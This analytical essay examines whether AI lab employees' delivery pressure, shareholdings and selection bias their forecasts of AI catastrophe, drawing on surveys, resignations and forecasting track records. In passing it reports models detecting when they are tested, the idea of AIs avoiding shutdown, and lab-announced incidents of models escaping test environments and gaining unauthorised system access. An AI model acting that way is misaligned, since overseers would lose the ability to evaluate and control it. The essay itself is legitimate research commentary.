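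Combining the two groups makes it hard to tell what industry staff think. For example, if the 27 industry staff expected 7% growth on average and the 25 policy researchers expected 3.5%, the average for all AI experts would be about 5.3%, the same as if both groups expected 5.3%.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its industry and policy members combined gave a median 23% chance of rapid progress, compared with 20% for economists and 15% for computer scientists. In both surveys, people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes expected slightly more from it than economists did. This is at most a hint about risk, because Karger and colleagues asked about growth, employment and inequality, not about how AI might go wrong.

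### What researchers worry about

A team at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article from late 2025, covers 3,718 answers, which Karanam and colleagues sorted into topics by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk, and the share was about the same in academia and industry.

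Of these surveys, this one comes closest to testing which risks people think of on their own, because respondents weren't given a list. The result counts against the idea that industry staff are less likely to think of extinction. But respondents were asked about their greatest worry, not everything that might go wrong. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction might still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. Karanam compares academia and industry only on existential risk, so the two groups' answers could differ in other ways.

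The 3.4% figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team counted alignment and control (4.0% of answers), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) as separate topics. Adding these to existential risk gives at most about 10%, and less if some answers touched on more than one topic. An answer about "rogue AI taking over" counted under existential risk, but one about handing important decisions to AI without knowing its aims counted under alignment. Lab staff who work on specific technical problems might be more likely to describe the same danger in terms of alignment.

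A small share is also hard to compare precisely. If 500 of the respondents worked in industry, for example, a share of 3.4% would have a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true figure for industry could be from about 2% to 5%.

### Safety researchers and everyone else

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked about the risks more directly. Of the 1,090 people Field emailed, 111 replied, including 73 academics, 18 people in industry and 10 AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows average ratings for four of them.

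| Statement | Industry | Academia | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.50 | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 |

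Industry staff were a little more likely than academics to think that people overstate the risks, as critics of the labs would expect, but they were a little less confident of being able to turn off a misbehaving AI. The averages are consistent with answers from only 14 industry staff and seven safety researchers, so some respondents probably skipped these questions. With so few people, the gap of 0.30 between industry and academia on whether the risks are overstated has a standard error of about 0.35, so it could easily be due to chance.

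Safety researchers and industry staff differ by 2.0 on the same statement, which is more than three standard errors. In this sample, a person's field of work seems to matter far more than whether they work for a company. But most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that attracts people already worried about AI, and Field was part of it too. These participants are not a random sample of safety researchers, let alone of those in frontier labs.

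Respondents also had to choose one description of their work. An alignment researcher at Anthropic could have chosen "AI safety researcher or professional" and so not been counted as industry. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel classifies people mainly by employer, so it would normally count the same person as industry. If lab alignment staff are as worried as Field's safety researchers, whether they count as industry could change the apparent gap between industry and academia.

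Field's results also suggest that outsiders may overlook failure modes because they don't know the relevant concepts. The survey covered instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. Among academics, 70% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts, perhaps because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who are already worried seek them out.

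### Differences between employers

In May 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, including staff at OpenAI, DeepMind and several research institutes, and people who had recently left OpenAI. The survey received 44 replies and recorded where respondents worked.

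One question was how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Answers varied widely by employer.

| Stated employer | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| All employers except MIRI, including OpenAI | 28% | 26% |
| None given | 45% | 35% |

OpenAI's respondents had the same median as everyone who named an employer other than MIRI, but a somewhat lower average. The gap between MIRI and everyone else was much larger. Because MIRI is outside the industry, a comparison between OpenAI and "outsiders" would depend heavily on how many of the outsiders worked at MIRI. MIRI's staff had no AI product to sell, but an organisation that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe may attract people who expect one.

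People who didn't name an employer gave higher estimates than most of those who did. People who expect disaster may prefer not to name their employer. If so, a comparison by employer could miss some of the most worried staff. But some of the 17 people who left the question blank may have worked at MIRI. Nobody named DeepMind, although its staff had received the survey.

Another survey from about the same time also shows how much the question and the sample can matter. It went to some of the same research institutes but not to OpenAI or DeepMind, and 75 people replied. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, even though the question included deliberate misuse, which should have raised the figure. MIRI staff made up a much smaller share of respondents than in the other survey. The answer options may also have lowered estimates, since they included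 14 values below 10% but only two above 90%.

The 2021 results are weak evidence about OpenAI's current staff. The company had not yet released ChatGPT, so its researchers probably felt much less pressure to deliver products than they do now.

### Who does not answer?

Even the more recent surveys included few people from industry. Murphy and colleagues listed 1,640 people to recruit from industry for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and 57 (3.5%) took part. The rate was about 8.5% for both computer scientists and economists and 11% for policy researchers. Karger and colleagues sent about 2,200 invitations to industry staff, and 30 people (roughly 1.4%) completed the survey. About four-fifths of those invitations went to people found through lists of well-funded AI companies rather than lists of leading models.

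Frontier lab staff seem to have been especially hard to recruit. Murphy and colleagues report that employees of top AI labs made up 18% of the people invited to the panel but only 8% of respondents, so they were about 40% as likely to take part as everyone else. The panel paid about $167 per survey, which may not tempt a well-paid engineer, and some employees may worry about what their company would think.

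People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has directed a lot of money and attention to AI risk, were more willing to respond, making up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues defined these ties broadly enough to include anyone whose work focused on AI safety.

They tried to correct for both imbalances by giving more weight to under-represented groups, and their main results hardly changed. But doubling the weight of a lab employee's answers only helps if that employee resembles the colleagues who did not reply. Suppose 20% of a lab's staff are very worried about catastrophe. If worried staff are three times as likely as their colleagues to answer a survey on AI, they will make up 43% of the lab's respondents. If they are only a third as likely, perhaps because they fear trouble at work, they will make up 8%.

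## Is accountability the cause of the differences?

Even if every lab employee answered every survey, we would learn little about the effect of accountability by comparing their average with that of outsiders. Selection effects can hide a real bias or produce a gap where there is no bias.

Suppose half of all AI researchers put the risk of a catastrophe at 20% and the other half at 2%. The labs employ only a small share of them, so outsiders are split about the same way and average 11%. One lab attracts more of the worried researchers, and 70% of its staff came in with the 20% estimate. If working there changed nobody's mind, its staff would average 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 2% = 14.6%. If working there lowered every estimate by a quarter, they would average 10.95%. A survey would then find almost no difference between the lab and outsiders, even though the job had lowered everyone's estimate there.

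| Staff who were worried when they joined | Effect of the job on each estimate | Lab average | Outsiders' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | None | 14.6% | 11% |
| 70% | Cuts it by a quarter | 10.95% | 11% |
| 30% | None | 7.4% | 11% |
| 30% | Raises it by half | 11.1% | 11% |

A lab that attracts unworried people would average 7.4% even if the job had no effect on them, and critics could easily mistake that for bias. If the job also made them exaggerate risks by half, the averages would not show the exaggeration. The small gaps in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel are therefore compatible with a large effect of accountability in either direction, or with none.

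In this example, individual answers would show whether staff were biased, because biased staff would give 15% or 1.5% instead of 20% or 2%. Real estimates don't fall into two distinct groups, so researchers would need to know what staff thought before the lab hired them.

### Two colleagues with the same fear

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers phrase things in the press "to sound sensible" but "express fear privately".

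Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that this was a personal estimate, not a company forecast. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, Hubinger later said that today's models seemed low risk and that the concern was future AI that repeatedly improves itself.

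Hubinger stayed at Anthropic. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers continue despite the risk partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible developers would otherwise get ahead. Coxon knew that argument and rejected it. Coxon and Hubinger therefore seem to have disagreed less about the danger than about whether working at a lab reduces or increases it.

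People who want to keep building AI can justify it by persuading themselves that their rivals are reckless, without lowering their estimate of the risk. Coxon told Axios that there "sometimes" seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. If that is right, delivery pressure may distort what staff believe about competitors, and a survey about only the risk of catastrophe wouldn't detect that.

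### Who joins and who leaves

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, and it has long presented itself as the more safety-minded lab (Huamani 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*), so we expect it to attract people who already worry about AI. Marks, for example, describes working on safety there in the hope of making extinction less likely.

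According to Calcalist, Coxon also wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understood them well. Both companies were competing to release models and preparing to sell shares, so pressure to deliver probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Selection is a more natural explanation, although working among worried colleagues could also make people more worried.

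The pattern of signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, is consistent with such a difference. The signatories, all employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Mowshowitz's post about the letter, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes estimates that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Signing is also a poor measure of how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is, because the letter mentioned a loss of control only in general terms and asked only for preparation. One signatory from Anthropic wrote that the current pace was not yet dangerous, and one from Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely.

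Departures could lower a lab's average risk estimate without anyone changing their mind. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists several people who left before Coxon. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026.

These well-known departures are too few to change averages much. If ten worried people left a lab with 5,567 staff, which was LinkedIn's figure for Anthropic, the 14.6% average in the example would fall by about 0.01 percentage points. Many unpublicized departures could have a larger effect. If a fifth of the worried staff left and nobody else did, the average would fall to 13.7%.

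Some people who leave one lab join another. Leike, who left OpenAI, signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee. A move like his changes the comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic but not the comparison between lab staff and outsiders.

### Shares

Employees who own part of a company have a reason to hope that its products are safe, but they may also have a reason to exaggerate how powerful those products are. Anthropic's staff have to stay for six months before they can keep any of their shares after leaving. Coxon left after four months, according to Axios' *Scoop*, which is based on an interview, and said, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." However, Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI. The blogger paddo (2026) writes in *I Agree With Jacob* that critics put Coxon's time at Anthropic at six weeks.

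In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026), Forlini argues that giving up the shares protects Coxon from the charge of profiting from the company while telling others not to. Giving them up is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but it is very little evidence about whether shares bias forecasts, because they probably didn't have much influence on someone willing to give them up. An employee whose judgement they did affect would be more likely to stay and say nothing.

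Hubinger's statement is more informative on this point because it came from a current employee, weeks before the company hoped to sell shares to the public. If Hubinger owns shares, as seems likely for a senior employee, a financial stake doesn't always prevent people from publicly giving a high estimate. The stake might still have lowered the estimate, since we don't know what figure Hubinger would give without it.

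Marks wrote that more senior employees of AI developers are generally more concerned. Senior staff presumably own more shares and answer for more of what the company delivers, so if shareholding or accountability strongly lowered risk estimates, we would expect the opposite. NASA showed the opposite pattern, with managers giving much lower risk estimates than engineers. However, Marks's observation is one person's impression. Senior people may also be more concerned because they joined earlier, when Anthropic was a small group that had broken away from OpenAI, or because they know more about future models.

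Anthropic went public in November 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. Its employees can now see every day what their shares are worth and whether a colleague's warning has moved the price.

### What staff can say

Until 2024, OpenAI's departing employees could lose money by criticising the company. In May of that year, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked them to sign agreements not to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose their vested shares. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back vested shares. OpenAI then dropped the terms.

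The next month, 13 people, most of them former OpenAI employees, published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about the risks of AI. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports that they accused AI companies of retaliating against people who raised safety concerns. Six of the 13 signed anonymously. An opinion survey of OpenAI's former staff taken before the agreements ended could have missed the people who disagreed with the company most.

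Speaking out has since become easier in at least some cases. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all signed the July letter by name. When a GitHub user copied its list of signatories, 267 of the 1,134 entries (24%) were anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). This proportion is not directly comparable with those of 2024, because the 2024 signatories were criticising AI companies, whereas Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording of the July letter (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

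| Employer | Signatories | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 191 | 35% |
| Anthropic | 533 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 18% |

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter, and Mowshowitz's post quotes no such statement from Google. That could explain why Google's staff were the most likely to withhold their names. But even at companies that supported the letter, around a fifth of signatories withheld theirs. They may have feared their managers or wanted to avoid strangers online. The list also leaves out anyone too nervous to sign.

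Seventy signatories added comments, and some fit the idea that people who deliver models choose milder words. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager on Anthropic's operations staff, called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans "insane and suicidal". But David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown. With so few comments, all from people who chose to write one, these contrasts could easily be due to chance.

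Executives' interviews offer some support for Coxon's claim about careful phrasing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. In September 2026 CNN's Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of MIRI (So8res, 2026) complains that Amodei changed the subject and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

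The questions were different, since things can go very badly without everyone dying, and some people would say 25% isn't all that high. Amodei also told CNN, according to paddo, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Still, a researcher who used only the Cooper interview would think Amodei sees much less risk than one who used the earlier figure. Neither interview shows what Amodei thinks in private.

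### Are the warnings marketing?

Many critics think the labs' staff and leaders exaggerate the danger because it makes their products sound powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes this argument about extinction warnings in general. Richard Seymour (2026), in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, adds that such warnings distract from the harm AI already does. Other critics suspect the labs of wanting regulation that would keep out smaller competitors. If these critics are right, accountability for delivery raises stated estimates of risk, and a survey of lab staff would overstate how dangerous they believe AI is.

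Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that experts without ties to AI companies are just as concerned. In a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 10% or more. This shows that people can reach such estimates without a commercial motive. But equal concern inside and outside the labs doesn't rule out exaggeration, as the example of the lab with mostly unworried staff shows.

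In his other main argument, Alexander compares the leaders of AI companies with their earlier selves. He writes that they gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. Selection can't explain that, because these are the same people. Commercial motives therefore did not create the leaders' fears, although such motives could still affect how strongly or how often the leaders express them. The argument doesn't cover ordinary employees, whose earlier opinions are rarely on record.

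The timing of Hubinger's post could support either side. Axios reported that many people saw it as either a terrible public relations mistake or deliberate fear marketing before the share offering. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* said the warning could complicate the offering. The offering's later success doesn't show that the warning helped, since investors had many other reasons to buy.

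If marketing were the main cause, we would expect people to sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon claims to have heard the reverse. This evidence is second-hand and comes from someone with a strong opinion, but a study could check it.

The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects both the labs' fears and the marketing explanation. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* argues that agents built on language models can't become superintelligent on their own. The systems that worry the labs are agents that have hacking tools and few safety checks, and that run unsupervised for long periods. Newport thinks companies could stop developing them with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue". He guesses they carry on because of an ideology in which superintelligence will save or destroy the world. If so, the labs' high estimates come mostly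 from selection, because people who already hold this ideology start the companies and take jobs there.

Outside critics can also believe a company's warnings but distrust the company. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement contrasting the company's "safety" branding with its attempt to build AI that improves itself. A reputation for taking risks seriously may be worth money, which would give staff a motive to express concern even if they are also pressured to release models.

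### Knowledge of unreleased models

Lab staff might give different forecasts because they have seen more. Axios gave this as a reason to take the September warnings seriously, since the people who issued them work with models the public can't use. Coxon said models now detect when someone is testing them, and called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

However, critics noticed that Coxon's posts contained little new information. Forlini reports that the journalist Ian Krietzberg told readers Coxon was not revealing non-public information about the companies' practices. According to Gizmodo, Coxon admitted to having no secrets about what industry leaders believe. Coxon also told Axios that Anthropic had not yet compromised safety to keep up with competitors, but the fear was that it would have to later.

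Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of catastrophe is similar to Hubinger's, and Lichtenberg traces it to 2023, long before the models of 2026. Hubinger also worries mainly about systems that nobody has built, and seeing an unreleased model gives only indirect evidence about them. Inside information may therefore matter more for forecasts about next year than for those about 2035.

Insiders and outsiders may disagree even when they have the same facts. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Marks cited the incidents as evidence that AIs often misbehave in ways developers can't reliably prevent. Newport thought they showed the danger of one narrow type of agent. If secret knowledge explained most of the disagreement between lab staff and outsiders, such announcements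 should have brought their estimates closer. Surveying a panel of both groups just before and after each announcement could measure whether that happens.

### Studies that could isolate the effect

A simple study would follow people before and after they leave a lab. Suppose leavers' average estimate of the risk rises from 8% to 12% over a year, while the average among colleagues who stay rises from 8% to 10%. News that affects everybody would explain two percentage points of the leavers' increase, and leaving might explain the other two. But people may leave because they have become more worried. Hinton, for example, said on leaving Google that general AI seemed closer than before. Researchers should concentrate on people who leave for unrelated reasons, such as a family move or an office closure. They should also analyze people who join another lab separately, since they are probably still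 accountable for a product.

To measure the effect of limits on speech, researchers could randomly assign staff to answer either by name or anonymously. Lower answers from the named group would be good evidence for Coxon's claim about careful phrasing, while higher answers would be good evidence for the marketing explanation.

Some employees may not trust a promise of anonymity, but survey researchers can protect them with randomised response. Each employee privately flips a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise answers truthfully whether they put the risk above 10%. Nobody can tell whether an individual said "yes" because of the coin, but if a share P of the staff say "yes", then the share who really put the risk above 10% is 2P − 1. If 65% say "yes", the true share is about 30%. The coin flips make the result less precise, and with 400 respondents the margin of error would be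 about nine percentage points. Anonymity also wouldn't remove a largely unconscious bias like that of the buyers' and sellers' agents.

Vesting dates could help test whether owning shares affects employees' risk estimates. If shares vest six months after an employee's start date, a survey could compare people who have been at the company for slightly less and slightly more than six months. The two groups should be similar in most other ways, so a sudden change in estimates at six months would suggest that shares matter. But new employees already expect to receive their shares, and that expectation could affect their estimates from the first day. The main change at six months is that employees can leave without losing those shares. The survey would have to keep including people who quit, because if many worried employees left just after the vesting date, concern would appear to fall suddenly.

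No one has yet run the most convincing study, a direct test that would randomly assign researchers at the same lab to help deliver a model or to review it for dangers. Everyone would already work at the lab, keep the same shares and see the same confidential results, so selection, money and knowledge could not explain a difference between the groups. Each person would give private estimates and a list of failure modes before and after, and judges who didn't know anyone's role could count the distinct, plausible items on each list.

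Such a study would not have to be very large. In the lab where 70% of staff are worried, a delivery role that cut each estimate by a quarter would lower the average by 3.65 percentage points. Researchers would need about 63 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level if they compared only the final estimates. They should need fewer if they also knew each person's earlier estimate. A frontier lab has enough staff for this, but it would have to assign people to release work at random, which managers may be reluctant to do.

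The groups would also have to differ in more than job titles. Reviewers who expect to return to the product team in six months may already care what its managers think, and people in the two groups would talk to each other. Both problems would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of a permanent job in delivery.

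## Whose AI forecasts have proved more accurate?

No experiment has tested how accountability for outcomes affects AI lab researchers' long-range risk forecasts, so the next best check is whose earlier forecasts came true. Track records are useful only if the old questions resemble the new ones, and nearly all the AI forecasts that can be checked so far are about what AI can do rather than the harm it might cause.

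### The 2022 tournament

The largest test so far is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 80 experts and 89 superforecasters worked alone at first, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and finally in mixed teams. The organisers set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030, so participants were mildly accountable for accuracy.

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

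The typical member of each group was no more accurate than two simple rules, which predicted that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not clearly beat the prediction that trends would continue.

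The two groups differed more on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three standard tests of language models (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
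| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. On each of the four results, the experts' probability was only about two to four times as high as the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, all four together would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts. But they all depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

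Experts may also have forecast AI more accurately partly because they were enthusiastic about it. They expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology too, and there their forecasts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. People who work on a technology may tend to expect a lot from it, which makes them look well informed when the technology does well.

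Other contests have given different rankings. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH and MMLU. The forecasters underestimated progress, and did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

Neither superforecasters nor experts have been consistently more accurate about AI, but both have tended to underestimate its progress. By the spring of 2026, superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected faster progress than the experts did on one important measure. Asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. Both groups expected AI to manage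 tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already managed tasks of three hours and six minutes.

### Were the experts lab staff?

We mostly don't know whose AI forecasts have proved more accurate. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, says the experts came from academia, industry and think tanks but doesn't say how many worked for AI companies. Only 32 of the 80 experts specialised in AI. Even if half of those had worked at frontier labs, 16 people would be too few for a reliable comparison with everyone else.

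Karger calls the experts a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The tournament therefore compares generalists with specialists who were unusually interested in existential risk. It gives some evidence about whether knowing a field helps people forecast it, but very little about the effect of accountability for delivery.

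The two groups disagreed far more about long-range risk than about the questions that have resolved. AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%. The participants with the best short-range scores didn't agree on one of these figures, and the correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-range risks were all close to zero.

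A modest relationship could still exist. With 169 participants, a correlation has to be about 0.15 to reach two standard errors. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and beliefs about AI risk is 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflects skill and the rest is luck. The observed correlation would then be about 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, and the tournament would have only an even chance of detecting it. The 38 questions covered bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so a good score might be only weak evidence of good judgement about AI.

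Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their opinions when the outcome was unlikely to embarrass them. If so, a lack of accountability for accuracy distorts long-range forecasts, and here it would have raised the estimates of risk.

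A more innocent explanation is that someone who thinks only very advanced AI is dangerous, and that it is decades away, would sincerely give low short-range forecasts and high long-range ones. But the worried participants also expected other people's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were, which suggests that they had spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

### What lab leaders predicted

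The heads of the labs have made many public predictions, some with dates. The AI Forecast Ledger lists among its misses Dario Amodei's March 2025 forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic has since said in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, a year after the deadline. So the forecast came true late, at least at Anthropic. Amodei did not make clear whose code he meant, and other companies may still be well below 90%.

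Two months later Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. US unemployment is still far below 10%, but the forecast period runs until 2030. Even then the forecast may be impossible to score, because Amodei said only that this "could" happen, and a low unemployment rate would be compatible with almost any probability he had in mind.

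In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction but criticizes it for being imprecise and including no intermediate predictions. Its author, an outside researcher, wrote a more exact definition and put the chance of meeting it at about 6%.

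Suppose Anthropic had meant a probability of 70%. The outsider would then have given a 94% chance that powerful AI would not arrive in time, about three times Anthropic's 30%. Anthropic would have given a 70% chance that it would, about 12 times the outsider's 6%. Its arrival would be much stronger evidence about whose forecast was better than its failure to arrive, because the outsider's forecast was more confident. Either way, the two sides would first have to agree on whether it had arrived.

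OpenAI's record is similar. Sam Altman forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, which also proved too early, though agents have since become common in software work. In October 2025 he set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, and that month OpenAI announced that it had built one.

That success is hard to interpret, because OpenAI set the goal, did the work and decided whether the result counted. A lab's head can spend billions of dollars to make a forecast about the lab's own products come true, but nobody at a lab is trying to bring about a predicted disaster, so skill at forecasting products may not carry over to forecasting disasters.

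The missed predictions all overestimated how quickly AI would advance. This may be because the forecasters needed to attract investors and employees, or because they underestimated how long their own projects would take. But people also start AI companies because they already expect rapid progress, and some who have left the companies make equally bold forecasts.

### Former staff and outsiders

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and four co-authors. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. In the scenario, clumsy AI agents appear in 2025, and by early 2026 AI makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms 50% faster. During 2027 AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything. Kokotajlo and his colleagues called the scenario roughly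 their median guess but thought the final stage could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* concludes that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. At that rate, a milestone that the scenario places two years after publication would take about three. One of the larger misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The scenario predicted a best score of 85% by mid-2025, but progress was slower. A forecast about AI operating a computer was more accurate. *Checking in on AI-2027* finds that Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within three percentage points of the August 2025 target in late September, though on a revised version of the test.

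The 65% also depends on how the graders averaged the results. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, depending on the method, but counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders preferred the lower figures, which made their own forecast look worse.

Other people have checked the scenario too. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) sorted 53 of its predictions in April 2026 as follows.

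| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind schedule | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker counts the first three rows as successes, which gives 51%. From the same judgements, a sceptic could get 26% by counting only the confirmed predictions, and an admirer could get 87% by leaving out everything "emerging" or untestable.

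Some of the most worried outsiders and some of the more sceptical ones have moved closer together. Forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, studied the scenario's models before publication and concluded that AI able to replace top programmers would take longer to arrive. They expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions at the labs and government intervention to slow progress. A year later they found many of the scenario's details "scarily close" to reality. Kokotajlo and colleagues spent 2025 moving towards FutureSearch's slower dates, then reversed course in early 2026, when Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Such frequent revisions may reflect open-mindedness or a tendency to give too much weight to the latest news.

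The scenario was less accurate on politics. In it, China starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and eventually merges its best researchers into one group. As of December, China's leading AI companies were still separate competitors.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, predicted human-level AI by 2027 in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade.

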